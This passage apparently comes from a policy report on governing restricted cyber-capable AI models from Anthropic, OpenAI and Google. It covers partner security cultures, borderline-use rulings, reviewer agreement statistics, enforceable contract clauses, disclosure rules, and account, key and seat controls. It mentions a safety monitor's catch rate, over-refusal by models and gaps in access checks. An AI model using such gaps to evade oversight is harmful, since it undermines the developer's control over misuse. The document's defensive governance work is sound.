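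The completion rate therefore measures permissiveness. A model that helped every criminal who asked would score 100%. To test whether a model takes account of authorisation, a tester would need pairs of requests that differ only in whether the authorisation letter is valid or expired. If the model completed 95% of both, it would be ignoring the letters. Even a large gap would show only that the model responds to what the letter says, because a forged letter can look as good as a real one.

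The number is still useful to approved testers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models, and a tester who moves from Sol to GPT-5.6-Cyber can expect far fewer interruptions. The developer can use the number to see how much of the judging has moved from the model to people and monitors. The monitors also need help, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases it was meant to catch in a test on difficult examples validated by specialists. Someone at the partner still has to decide what its staff should ask for, which is partly why OpenAI advises users to specify in advance which systems and actions they have authorised.

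### How partners' habits differ

Whoever judges whether a use is defensive brings the habits of their workplace. The table below gives a first guess at those habits for five types of partner, based on whom each one answers to and how a mistake would harm it. These guesses are not research findings, and a developer should check them with each partner.

| Partner | Risk tolerance | Record-keeping | Reporting mistakes | Deference to rules |
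|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Low where a test could interrupt payments | Formal, because regulators and auditors ask for records | Through official channels, perhaps after legal review | High; staff may refuse permitted work if no internal policy covers it |
| Security vendor | Higher, because customers pay for speed | Rich technical logs, weaker records of who approved what | Fast inside the company, reluctant in public | Strongest for rules that customers check |
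| Offensive testing firm | High inside the agreed scope, low outside it | A scope document and a report for each client | To the client first; confidentiality may keep the developer from hearing | Staff treat the client's letter as the main rule |
| Volunteer maintainer | Varies with the person and the project | Public code history, few written approvals | Often openly, on the project's bug tracker | Project customs count for more than corporate policy |
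| Government agency | Low for public embarrassment, sometimes high for an urgent mission | Extensive, but secrecy laws may prevent sharing | Up the chain of command | Law and orders come before a supplier's terms |

Suppose a tester at each of these partners discovers that the model has followed a link and probed a supplier's server. The bank employee might file an incident report that reaches the developer three weeks later, after the lawyers have read it. The maintainer might post a public apology within the hour, with enough detail to help an attacker. Although both testers would be acting honestly, the delay and the public detail would each cause the developer a problem.

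Research gives little support for assuming that a partner behaves like its sector. *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour*, a master's dissertation by de Bruin (2024), compared scores for secure behaviour across 17 industries, using 9,468 records from the security-training company KnowBe4. The averages differed, but de Bruin attached little value to the significance figures because some industries had few records and the spread of scores varied too much between industries for the usual statistical test. In a separate set of European data, the best model de Bruin built from six measures of national culture explained only about 9% of the variation in people's secure behaviour.

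A survey by the security company Bridewell asked organisations in six sectors to name their biggest cybersecurity challenges. Complying with regulations was among them for 28% of respondents in finance, 23% in government, and between 25% and 31% in the other sectors. These figures do not show a large difference between finance and government. However, they come from a company that sells security services, and they measure worries, which may have little to do with conduct.

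Security culture also varies within a single organisation. Bach and Kaiser (2026), in *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture*, invited all 21,148 employees and external workers of one global services company to complete a questionnaire in July and August 2025, and 6,502 replied. The questions covered nine areas, including passwords, knowledge of policies and incident reporting. Line managers scored higher than other staff in seven of the nine. External workers on fixed-term contracts scored lower in eight comparisons between groups and higher in none.

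These differences were small. No single characteristic, such as age or type of contract, accounted for more than about 2% of the variation in any area. The measurements were also rough, with internal consistency (how well answers to questions on the same topic agree) ranging from 0.23 to 0.67, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Bach and Kaiser had kept the questionnaire short to save working time, and staff were describing their own behaviour. Still, being a manager made more difference to incident-reporting scores than any other characteristic, so a developer that asks only a partner's security lead whether staff admit mistakes may get a more favourable answer than the testers would give.

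*When Technology Isn't Enough* (Bach, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at DNV, a company that inspects and certifies industrial systems. The pilot combined a survey with interviews and found that few employees knew what the security policies said or where to find them. In one country very few people answered the survey. The likely reason was a local rule against links in emails, and some staff had mistaken the invitation for a phishing attack. A developer that sent its partners a questionnaire could similarly mistake a low response rate for indifference when staff were being careful.

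An organisation's size seems to matter more than its line of business, at least for formal procedures. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), 76% of large businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of the smallest. After a breach or attack, 81% of businesses told their directors and 62% kept an internal record, but only 40% reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside. Charities were less likely than businesses to have a formal plan (19% against 25%) but more likely to keep a record afterwards (73% against 62%). A partner without a formal plan may therefore still keep good incident records.

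These are ordinary organisations and most of the attacks they faced were phishing emails, so partners in a restricted programme may do better. The survey is also no guide to two of the five types in the table, because DSIT and the Home Office excluded sole traders, who probably include some people who maintain software alone, and public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities.

A developer can't buy a proven test of security culture either. *Developing a cyber security culture* (Uchendu, 2021) reviewed ten years of research and found that very few of the proposed frameworks had been evaluated in real organisations. No one has published a study of the partners in a restricted model programme. The developer would learn more by asking each partner about an actual event, such as the last time one of its testers went outside the agreed scope. It can ask who noticed, who heard about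 it and how long that took, and then request a redacted copy of the record. A firm that reports no such event in ten years of testing is probably failing to detect them.

### Building a shared reading

Neither developer publishes rulings on individual borderline cases. Anthropic invites comments on its categories by email. OpenAI asks users to report any clearly defensive request that it has blocked, and to include the exact message, the model, the time and a short redacted description of the task. This helps when the model refuses too much, but not when a tester is unsure whether to go ahead with a task the model will carry out.

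The proposed procedure for those cases begins with a written collection of borderline examples. Each should state the activity, the target, the permission and the user's tier, because people who read "test the client's website" will fill in the missing facts differently. Partners should supply many of the examples, since they know where their staff hesitate. The rulings below are proposals based on the companies' published rules.

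| Borderline case | Fact that decides it | Proposed ruling |
|---|---|---|
| A bank engineer runs an exploit for a published flaw on a copy of the bank's own server to check a patch | The bank controls the copy, and nothing else is connected to it | Allow, if the engineer's tier covers validation |
| A client's letter permits tests of "all our web services", but another company hosts the login page | Whether the host has agreed | Stop at the login page until the host agrees |
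| A red team wants to copy customer records out of its own company's network to show that a thief could | Whether the records are real | Allow with dummy records that the company has planted; otherwise ask for a ruling |
| A retailer wants to flood its own website with traffic before a sale | Whether a capped load test counts as a denial-of-service attack | Ask for a ruling before starting |
| A security vendor finds stolen data on a criminal's server and wants to break in and delete it | Nobody with authority over the server has given permission | Refuse, despite the good motive |
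| A government team wants to test a privately owned water plant under a legal power | Whether the developer accepts that power as authorisation | Wait for written confirmation, and check that the tier covers critical infrastructure |

The developer should name one person, with a deputy for holidays, to decide the cases that the collection leaves open. It should also commit to answering partners by a deadline, perhaps one working day for urgent questions. Each partner should name a reviewer who answers its own staff's questions and passes on only the hard ones. A committee might make better decisions, but a tester in the middle of an engagement can't wait for its next meeting and will probably guess without an answer.

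The developer should send every ruling to all partners, after removing the name of the partner that asked and any detail that would help an attacker. Each ruling should include its date, the facts that decided it and a short reason. If the developer later changes its mind, the new ruling should apply only from its own date, so that partners are not in breach for having relied on the old one. Sharing rulings carries some risk, because a dishonest user could learn which story to tell. The risk is smaller if rulings depend on documents, such as a signed letter from the host, rather than on the wording of a prompt.

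Comparison tests show whether any of this is working. Every few months, and whenever a new model arrives, the developer sends the same cases to each partner's reviewer. Reviewers answer alone, without seeing the rulings or one another's answers. Some cases should be new each time, because reviewers remember old ones. A few should be easy, to catch reviewers who have misunderstood the instructions.

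### Two reviewers and 100 cases

Suppose the bank's reviewer and Harrow Lane's reviewer judge the same 100 cases. Both allow the same 60 and refuse the same 20. Of the remaining 20, each allows 10 that the other refuses.

| | Harrow Lane allows | Harrow Lane refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank allows | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Bank refuses | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 80 cases, so raw agreement is 80%. Some of that agreement would occur even if neither of them read the cases. If each allowed 70% at random, both would allow about 49 cases (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and both would refuse about 9 (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), for an expected agreement of 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two reviewers have covered:

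kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers scored about halfway between the two. With only 100 cases, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.71, so a small change from one test to the next is weak evidence that agreement has changed.

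For enforcement, the refusals matter more than the average. Each reviewer refused 30 cases, 10 of which the other would have allowed. If the developer treated the bank's judgement as the standard, it could accuse Harrow Lane's testers of breaches that their own reviewer had approved in good faith. Using Harrow Lane's judgement as the standard would create the same problem for the bank. The developer would struggle to defend a suspension in any of those 20 disputed cases unless it had already issued a ruling that both partners had seen.

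Refusal totals alone would have hidden the disagreement, because both reviewers refused exactly 30 cases. The even split in their disagreements also suggests that they draw the line in different places, rather than one being stricter overall, which points to an unclear definition. Had all 20 disagreements gone the same way, with the bank refusing 40 cases and Harrow Lane 20, kappa would have been nearly the same, at about 0.55, but the developer would need to discuss risk tolerance with one or both partners. The developer should therefore always look at the table as well as kappa.

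Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. Both might allow a test on a hosted login page that the developer would forbid, so the developer should record its own answers alongside theirs. If both partners and the developer would refuse a use, the developer can act firmly against a user who goes ahead with it. If the partners disagree, the developer should first decide whether the use is allowed, then enforce that decision only against later conduct. But if the user was causing serious harm, the developer may need to cut off access immediately and settle who was at fault afterwards.

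One ruling can settle several disagreements. If 12 of the 20 disputed cases involved systems that another company hosts, a clear ruling on hosting might lead the reviewers to agree on all 12, with six allowed and six refused. Agreement would rise to 92% and kappa to about 0.81, leaving eight disputed cases for the next discussion.

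## Writing a contract that can be enforced

A ruling that testers must stop at a hosted login page binds Harrow Lane only if the firm has agreed in its contract to follow the developer's rulings. The contract should refer to the rulings by date so that either side can later show which ones applied. It should also entitle the developer to evidence, because a partner under suspicion has little reason to volunteer any.

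### The documents a partner accepts

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* are its general contract with business customers, and its *Usage Policy* lists what users may not do. The *Service Specific Terms* add rules for particular products and override the general contract where the two conflict. They also provide for separate programme terms, which an applicant must accept before getting access. Partners can download the programme terms they accepted, but Anthropic's public list of legal documents does not include them. The list also omits the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, which partners must accept before they serve customers, so outsiders cannot tell what the addendum requires.

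OpenAI publishes even less contract language about restricted models. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have sections on synthetic voices and financial plugins but none on Daybreak. API customers must follow OpenAI's technical documentation, but many of Daybreak's limits appear on help pages on a different site. Daybreak users must agree to the Cyber Abuse Policy. Unless a partner's own agreement refers to the help pages, its lawyers could dispute whether everything on those pages is contractually binding.

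Before anyone can switch on Claude Mythos in a Google Cloud project, an administrator normally has to accept Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* and confirm that they have authority to bind the organisation. Anthropic's terms still govern the use of Claude there, according to Google's guidance on abuse monitoring, so a single request can breach agreements with both companies.

Partners in the same programme may also have different contracts. When Anthropic reorganised its verification programme in October, Glasswing members kept their existing terms for the models they already used. The partner register therefore needs another row to record which version of each document the partner accepted and when.

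### Evidence and remedies, clause by clause

An enforceable clause describes conduct that somebody could later prove. The evidence and remedies below are proposals, though several borrow from published contracts.

| Clause | Evidence that would prove a breach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Prompts and replies, set beside the owner's permission or the lack of one | Suspend the user; remove the partner if the breach was deliberate |
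| Named users and accounts | Sign-in records that do not match the approved list | Close the account and require fresh approval for its users |
| Security duties | A dated attestation and a setting or device record that contradicts it | Set a deadline for repair; suspend access if the partner misses it |
| Logging and review | Missing partner logs, or a retention setting that someone switched off | Suspend access until logging resumes |
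| Audit and information | A written request, its deadline and the partner's refusal or silence | Suspend access; charge the partner for a repeat audit |
| Incident notice | Internal tickets or messages showing when staff first knew | Recover the costs that the delay caused; withdraw the chance to put the breach right |
| Subcontractors | An outside firm's invoice and its staff's sign-ins | Remove the firm; hold the partner liable for what it did |
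| Confidentiality | The disclosed text, its date and the date of the software fix | Seek a court order against further disclosure, and damages |
| Suspension | Requests from a second account after the developer suspended the first | Terminate without a chance to put the breach right |
| Termination | A missing deletion certificate, or model use after the end date | Seek a court order and recover costs |
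| Surviving duties | Later disclosure of an unfixed flaw, or refusal of a late audit | Seek a court order and damages |

### Purpose, users and security duties

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's authorisation. It permits security testing if the user owns or operates the system, has the owner's authorisation, or is working within an authorised bug bounty. This test is workable because owners usually give permission in writing. But the policy's section on computer systems does not require the user to keep that document or show it to Anthropic. If Harrow Lane says it lost a client's letter, the developer has to ask the client whether the letter ever existed.

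A partner contract can require the partner to keep a record of the system owner's permission for every test and to produce it within, say, two working days. A missing record is then a breach in itself, so the developer does not have to prove that the owner refused permission. The record should state the limits of the permission.

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement limited each user account to one person, banned sharing login details, and made the customer responsible for everything that happened under its account (OpenAI, 2025). The last provision helps a developer that can see an account but not the person using it. If two testers share a login and one attacks a stranger's server, the developer can hold their firm responsible without proving which of them did it. It would still need to identify the attacker to ban only that person.

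Security duties usually begin as attestations. The contract should turn each one into a continuing promise, because a statement that was true at signing may later become false. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* has useful wording for this, although it covers firms that promote and support Anthropic's services, and membership does not itself give them access to any model. Anthropic can end the agreement immediately if a firm's statement was materially false when made, or if the statement later became inaccurate and the firm failed to disclose the change.

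OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) sets a stricter duty for the company's own subcontractors, who must tell OpenAI without delay when they discover a gap in their controls and submit a repair plan for approval. A partner contract could combine the two companies' rules by giving a partner time to repair any gap it reports and letting the developer terminate immediately if the partner hides one. Without this distinction, a security lead who finds that one team has stopped using managed laptops may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

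### Logging without a right to inspect

Under its addendum, Google may store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 30 days. During that time it may examine them with automated tools or, where necessary, have authorised staff read them, but only to check for safe and compliant use. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* give it a similar right for Covered Models, which overrides any promise of zero data retention. That clause states no time limit. When a partner uses a Covered Model through a cloud platform, the same terms let Anthropic process the prompts and outputs on the partner's behalf.

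These rights have exceptions. If a model's developer grants a project zero data retention, Google exempts that project from the whole addendum, including the duties on resale, unless another agreement restores them. Google has different terms for its own restricted model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). It keeps that model's logs inside the customer's environment and, by default, exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review. Google may therefore have the least evidence about its largest customers, since they are the most likely to negotiate.

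Google's addendum and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* contain no right to inspect a partner's premises or records. Both companies rely instead on data that passes through the service. A March 2024 version of Anthropic's terms for Google's cloud gave it a broader right, requiring customers to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they used the service (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic and OpenAI have also written full audit clauses for other business relationships.

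| Document | Whom it covers | Right to inspect premises or records |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Advanced AI Safety Addendum | Google Cloud customers using designated advanced models | None |
| Anthropic, Service Specific Terms | Anthropic's business customers, including those in access programmes | None |
| Anthropic, Cyber Defender Partner Addendum | Partners that serve customers | Unknown, because the text is not public |
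| OpenAI, Service terms | Users of OpenAI's services | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Partner Network Agreement | Firms in a separate business partner network | Relevant books and records, until one year after the agreement ends |
| OpenAI, Professional services security measures | OpenAI's subcontractors | Documents, evidence and facilities, until one year after the agreement ends |

The unpublished programme terms may contain an audit right too. If they do not, a developer that doubts a partner's background checks can ask for proof and suspend access if the partner provides none, but it cannot insist on seeing the files.

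Anthropic's network clause would need some changes before it suited restricted models. It requires reasonable notice, and Anthropic pays for the review. But "books and records" suggests accounts and invoices, and a partner could argue about whether the phrase covers laptop settings or a client's permission letter. A bank or a rival software company may also refuse to let a developer's employees read its security files. A better clause would name the records and allow an independent auditor, for example:

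> During this agreement and for one year afterwards, the Partner will show its user list, security logs, device records and permission letters to the Developer, or to an independent auditor whom both accept. It will do so within ten working days of a written request, or within two if the Developer gives reasons for suspecting serious misuse. The Partner may hide clients' names if the auditor can still match each test to its permission.

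This only works if the partner has kept the records. OpenAI requires subcontractors to keep security logs for at least a year, link privileged actions to a named person or an approved service account, and hand over relevant logs on request. Neither Google's addendum nor Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* requires the partner to keep its own logs. A year is a sensible minimum, because the partner's logs would then last far longer than the developer's own copy of the prompts.

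### When the partner must report an incident

In its network agreement, Anthropic gives firms 72 hours to report a confirmed security incident that affects its confidential information. OpenAI gives subcontractors 24 hours, and its deadline also covers incidents they reasonably suspect.

The word "confirmed" matters more than the number of hours. Suppose Harrow Lane discovers that a tester has posted a model key in a public code repository. The firm may not know whether a stranger has used the key, and the developer's records are the best place to find out. If the firm waits for confirmation before calling the developer, it delays the check that could provide it. A restricted-model contract should therefore count the hours from reasonable suspicion and accept an incomplete first report.

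The notice clause should also cover misuse by approved staff. If it covers only unauthorised access, it might exclude a tester who signs in properly and then attacks the wrong company.

### Work for customers and contractors

Anthropic counts bug bounty research as internal use if the partner does it independently and within the bounty's rules. For external use, the approval a partner can get depends on how directly the customer can access the model.

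- A managed service, which Harrow Lane has applied to offer, gives the customer only finished work that the partner's staff have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, customers use something the partner built but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these applications only for Defense Access with data retention switched on.
- An unconstrained product is any other product for customers, including one that lets them write prompts. Anthropic does not yet accept these applications.

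In October, Anthropic was accepting only expressions of interest for constrained products, so the rules have already loosened once. A partner that serves customers without approval can be removed from the programme.

Clients of a managed service can gradually end up with raw model output, for example if a busy tester starts pasting the model's replies into their reports after a quick glance. The developer could prove this by comparing its stored replies with the reports. The contract could also require a named reviewer to sign each report, because without a signature the two sides would be left arguing about how carefully someone had reviewed it.

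OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak rules are stricter about client work. OpenAI defines internal-only use as a team's own authorised work and excludes security services the team offers to outsiders. Since OpenAI also lets Daybreak users test other people's systems with permission, a client's letter may authorise Harrow Lane's test without making it internal. The prompt would look the same for internal and external work, so the best evidence of external use would be an invoice or a statement of work.

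Companies that want to serve customers have to go through OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*. It offers one route for products with bounded workflows and selected outputs, and another for managed services in which the partner's trained staff operate the model. The programme began with GPT-5.5 under Trusted Access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak Cyber program*. OpenAI does not publish the contract on the programme's page, so outsiders cannot compare its limits with Anthropic's.

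Google's addendum contains the clearest published flow-down clause. A reseller that supplies an advanced model to a customer outside Google's standard terms must put equivalent duties in that customer's contract. The contract must also give Google third-party beneficiary rights, which let Google enforce those duties even though it never signed the contract. Without those rights, Google would have to pursue the reseller and rely on it to pursue the customer.

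That clause covers resale and supply, but it does not clearly cover a freelance tester who uses a bank's account to work on the bank's own systems. OpenAI's subcontractor rules are a better template for this case because they require a written agreement with at least equal protections, and written approval before any outside firm gets access. The developer should ask to see that agreement before it approves the outside firm.

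### How Glasswing's secrecy rules changed

When Glasswing began, its confidentiality terms kept partners' findings inside the programme. According to Quartz, partners had asked for secrecy because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their membership became known.

These fears were reasonable for a partner's own weaknesses, but many organisations run the same software. If a large bank found a flaw in a widely used payment program, a small bank outside Glasswing could have the same flaw and no access to Mythos. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reported that the change allowed it to share Mythos findings formally with community and regional banks for the first time.

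Anthropic began telling partners about looser terms in mid-May, and Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported them on 18 May. Partners could disclose their membership and decide for themselves whether to share findings, tools, best practices and code. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists permitted recipients including other security teams, regulators, industry bodies, open-source maintainers and the press. Partners still had to follow responsible disclosure, which generally means giving a maintainer time to fix a flaw before publishing details that attackers could use.

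On the day of the announcement, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic US congressman, released a letter arguing that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic had already begun informing partners, so the letter alone cannot explain the decision. American Banker reported that Gottheimer also urged OpenAI to adopt the same approach. OpenAI's overview and onboarding pages for Daybreak do not address whether partners may share findings.

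The original rules had not stopped all disclosure. On 21 April Mozilla released fixes for 271 Firefox flaws found with Mythos. On 13 May Palo Alto Networks published 26 vulnerabilities, when it usually publishes fewer than five a month, although it may have received the new terms by then. Both companies had found flaws in their own products, which they could fix themselves. The secrecy was more likely to do harm when a flaw affected organisations other than the one that found it. None of these reports identifies an attack that the secrecy made possible, so how much harm it did is unknown.

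The original clause appears to have treated several kinds of information alike. A better one would let each partner decide whether to reveal its membership and its own weaknesses, but would require it to report flaws in other people's software to the maintainers. It would also restrict working exploits until users have had time to install a fix. The May revision only allows partners to share information and does not require them to, so a small bank still depends on a larger one choosing to warn it.

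### Suspension, termination and surviving duties

A developer needs to be able to suspend access before it can prove a breach. Under the *Usage Policy*, Anthropic can warn a user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access if it suspects a violation. The *Service Specific Terms* let it suspend a partner's programme access with whatever notice the programme terms require, which may be none. Google may first ask the customer to explain, and reserves suspension or termination for abuse that is severe, repeated or left unaddressed.

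Partners bear most of the harm from a mistaken suspension. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes Anthropic's Commercial Terms of June 2025, in which Anthropic accepted no liability for losses caused by a service suspension. Under such terms, a hospital could lose the model during an attack and receive no compensation, even if the flag that led to the suspension was false. A fairer clause would keep the low threshold for suspension but require the developer to give a reason, name a contact and review the decision by a set time.

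Termination usually requires more. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, since replaced, gave a customer 30 days to cure (put right) a material breach. Anthropic's network agreement allows ten business days, but lets Anthropic terminate at once for a breach of the *Usage Policy* that creates a material safety or security risk. A cure period makes sense for an expired certificate but makes little sense for an attack on a stranger's server, because the partner cannot undo the intrusion.

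The contract should also state which terms continue after access ends. Under Anthropic's network agreement, the confidentiality and dispute terms continue, the firm must return or destroy programme materials, and Anthropic may audit the firm's records for another year. Google's addendum lasts as long as the cloud project and has no survival clause of its own. For a restricted model, the continuing duties should include protecting details of unfixed flaws and keeping records in case of an audit after access ends. The duties of employees who leave the partner should be set out in their own agreements with it.

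Ending a contract can also destroy evidence. Under its older terms, OpenAI promised to delete a customer's content within 30 days of termination unless the law required otherwise. A developer that made a similar promise could lose the prompts it needed if it terminated a partner before investigating. The contract should let the developer keep records relevant to an open investigation or dispute, but only until the matter closes.

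### Where contracts stop helping

Suppose a careless partner lets a stranger use its account, and the stranger's attack costs a hospital $5 million. OpenAI's older terms generally limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A partner that had paid $60,000 would owe OpenAI at most that much for ordinary carelessness. The cap did not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring. If the hospital sued OpenAI over a use that broke the agreement, OpenAI could therefore try to recover the full amount from the partner. A four-person testing firm probably could not pay it. The developer can require insurance, but should check whether the policy covers attacks made through the firm's own tools.

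Legal action is also slow, especially abroad. Anthropic's network agreement gives the parties 45 days to settle a dispute informally before either can begin arbitration. Arbitration takes place in Dublin for firms in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and in San Francisco for everyone else. Courts in most countries recognise foreign arbitration awards under the 1958 New York Convention, but the winner may still have to ask a local court to seize assets. The agreement lets either side seek an urgent court order in the meantime, but the developer can switch off an account long before a court considers the request.

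Public bodies may refuse standard terms. Anthropic's terms for US federal buyers, which the reseller Carahsoft publishes, require federal bodies to comply only with federal law in meeting their data-processing duties. US agencies generally cannot promise an unlimited indemnity, because the Antideficiency Act stops them from committing money that Congress has not provided. The *Usage Policy* lets Anthropic tailor use restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Before negotiating, a developer should decide which clauses it can give up and which it would deny access without. An agency might reasonably reject a private company's inspectors but accept an audit by its own inspector general.

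A contract must also leave people free to speak to the authorities. OpenAI forbids subcontractors to tell a regulator about a security incident involving its data or systems unless OpenAI directs them to or the law requires it. A developer should not copy this rule into a restricted-model contract, though it may help a company coordinate notices about customer data. Under such a rule, a partner that wanted to warn a national cybersecurity agency voluntarily would need permission from the company whose model was involved. Anthropic's network agreement has a narrower version of the same problem, because its confidentiality exception covers disclosures required by law but does not mention voluntary ones.

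Some laws override confidentiality clauses. In the United States, for example, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. An employee who reads a broad confidentiality clause may not know this and may stay silent. The contract should therefore state plainly that partners and their staff may give information to regulators, police and other competent authorities without asking or notifying the developer.

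## Controlling accounts, keys and seats

Account settings can block a request before the model answers it, whether it comes from a thief or a careless employee, while most contract terms help only after somebody has broken them.

### Six checks on one request

Suppose a tester at Harrow Lane asks a restricted model to write an exploit. The developer's system should check that the firm has approval, that an administrator has turned on access in the relevant compartment of the firm's account, and that the tester is a member of that compartment. It should also check the credential, the network the request comes from and the requested model. Anthropic calls the compartment a workspace. OpenAI calls it a project when customers connect their own software through its programming interface (API), and a workspace when their staff use ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex.

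A failure at any point should deny restricted access, even if the other five checks succeed.

| Link in the chain | Condition | A break that should stop the request |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The developer has approved the firm for this tier | The developer withdraws the approval |
| Workspace or project | An administrator has switched on access there | The tester works in the firm's default workspace |
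| User | The tester is a member or has the right role | The firm's bookkeeper sends the same request |
| Credential | The key or token is current and belongs to that workspace | The tester uses a key from another project |
| Network | The request comes from an approved address | The tester connects through hotel Wi-Fi |
| Model | The approval covers the model named in the request | A firm with ordinary Red approval asks for GPT-6 Cyber |

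After approval, an administrator or owner at the customer usually still has to turn access on. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an owner of the customer's API organisation enables it for a project, which someone who owns only that project cannot do. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, only an organisation's administrators or owners can attach a grant, the record of its approval, to a workspace. Neither company lets a customer enable access in its default project or workspace, where new staff and old experiments tend to accumulate. On Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, however, access turns on automatically after approval.

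Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems respond differently when part of the access setup is wrong. In Anthropic's Console, the website where customers manage API access, an expired token produces an authentication error, and a request from the wrong workspace can get the reply that the model does not exist. OpenAI's systems often fall back to ordinary behaviour. A request to GPT-6 Sol that omits the Daybreak setting still gets an answer, but with standard safeguards. This fallback is sensible when the restricted version is a public model with fewer safeguards, but GPT-6 Cyber has no public version, so the only safe fallback is to return no answer.

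OpenAI has new partners test that their access works by asking the model to reproduce the React flaw on a local machine. Its onboarding guide has no test to show that access fails when it should. A partner's administrator could run one by trying each break in the table during set-up and after every change, then saving the dated results for audit. OpenAI says project changes can take about 15 minutes to apply and workspace changes about 10. Switching access off may take as long, so in an emergency the administrator should also revoke the project's keys.

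### Workspaces and seats

Separate workspaces limit how far a mistake can spread. Anthropic advises partners with several tiers to keep each grant in its own workspace, role or cloud account, and not to give grants to staff who don't do security work. A partner can also run its customer-facing products in a workspace without the grant, so that customers' prompts never reach the less restricted model.

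Anthropic's Team plan can't provide this separation because Defense Access applies to every user on the plan. If a software company has 30 people on one Team plan, the marketing staff get the same cyber access as the security engineer. To follow Anthropic's advice, the company would have to move its security work to a Console or Enterprise account.

In the higher tiers, Anthropic caps approved users at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Every organisation administrator takes a seat, including those who never use the model. A power company with 15 testers and 12 other administrators would need 27 seats and exceed the Specialized cap. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose programme access until the number falls back within it. Read literally, this rule would also cut off analysts on a lower tier who did not contribute to the excess.

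This penalty gives partners a strong reason to keep their lists short and have few administrators, which is good practice. But one administrator who adds a 26th person could lock a whole team out during an incident. If the system blocked the 26th addition instead, it would enforce the same cap without the outage.

A seat cap also limits accounts rather than people, so two testers who share a login take one seat. An internal tool could pass requests from hundreds of employees through a single service account (an identity for software rather than a person). Anthropic's set-up instructions don't specify whether service accounts count towards the cap.

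Capping each partner's seats does not cap the total number of people with access. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations filled 25 seats, about 5,000 people would have access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought thousands of people probably had access across the early Glasswing companies and that a leak was bound to happen.

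### Signing in, and from where

With single sign-on, staff reach the model through their employer's login system. The employer can then apply its usual rules, and closing somebody's company account also stops them signing in to the model. But Anthropic warns that verifying a company's web domain changes nothing for existing users until the company sets up single sign-on and explicitly enforces it. OpenAI requires Daybreak Red organisations to enforce single sign-on in every organisation or workspace where they use Red.

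Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. If that proof is a six-digit code, a fake login page can collect it and immediately use it on the real site. Phishing-resistant methods, such as hardware security keys and passkeys, tie the proof to the real site's address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. These methods don't help if malware takes over a session after the user has signed in, or if the user deliberately gives someone else access.

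A network allowlist accepts requests only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic says in *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* (2026) that it checks the source address of every authenticated request, but it offers the feature only on Enterprise plans. OpenAI requires an allowlist by default for API access to GPT-6 Cyber. This check would stop a thief who copies a credential to a home computer, but probably not one who has broken into the partner's network or its remote-access service.

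None of Anthropic's three tiers lists an allowlist for incoming requests among its requirements. The higher tiers do require outbound network controls, which limit where a partner's computers can connect. These controls might stop a tester's tool from reaching a third party's server, but they would not stop someone from using a stolen key on another computer.

### Required settings at each tier

The last column of this table shows whether Anthropic documents a check by its own system or asks the partner only for an attestation.

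| Control | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate workspace in the Console | Required | Required | Required | System |
| API keys in the Console | Must expire within seven days; not allowed after 15 December 2026 | Off | Off | System |
| User cap | None by default | 75 | 25 | System |
| Multi-factor authentication | Any kind; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Attested |
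| Company-domain accounts | Not listed | Required | Required | Attested |
| Organisation-controlled devices | Not listed | Required | Required | Attested |
| Outbound network controls | Not listed | Required | Required | Attested |
| Background checks | Not listed | Required | Required | Attested |
| Single sign-on | Not listed | Not listed | Required | Attested |
| Managed devices with malware protection | Not listed | Not listed | Required | Attested |

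Anthropic's instructions spell out the rule at each tier for only one security setting, API keys, though the Console may check more than the instructions mention. Applicants for the two higher tiers attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, yet the Console requires them to turn the keys off altogether. The attestation might be meant for access through other routes, such as cloud accounts, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, so a partner should follow the stricter rule.

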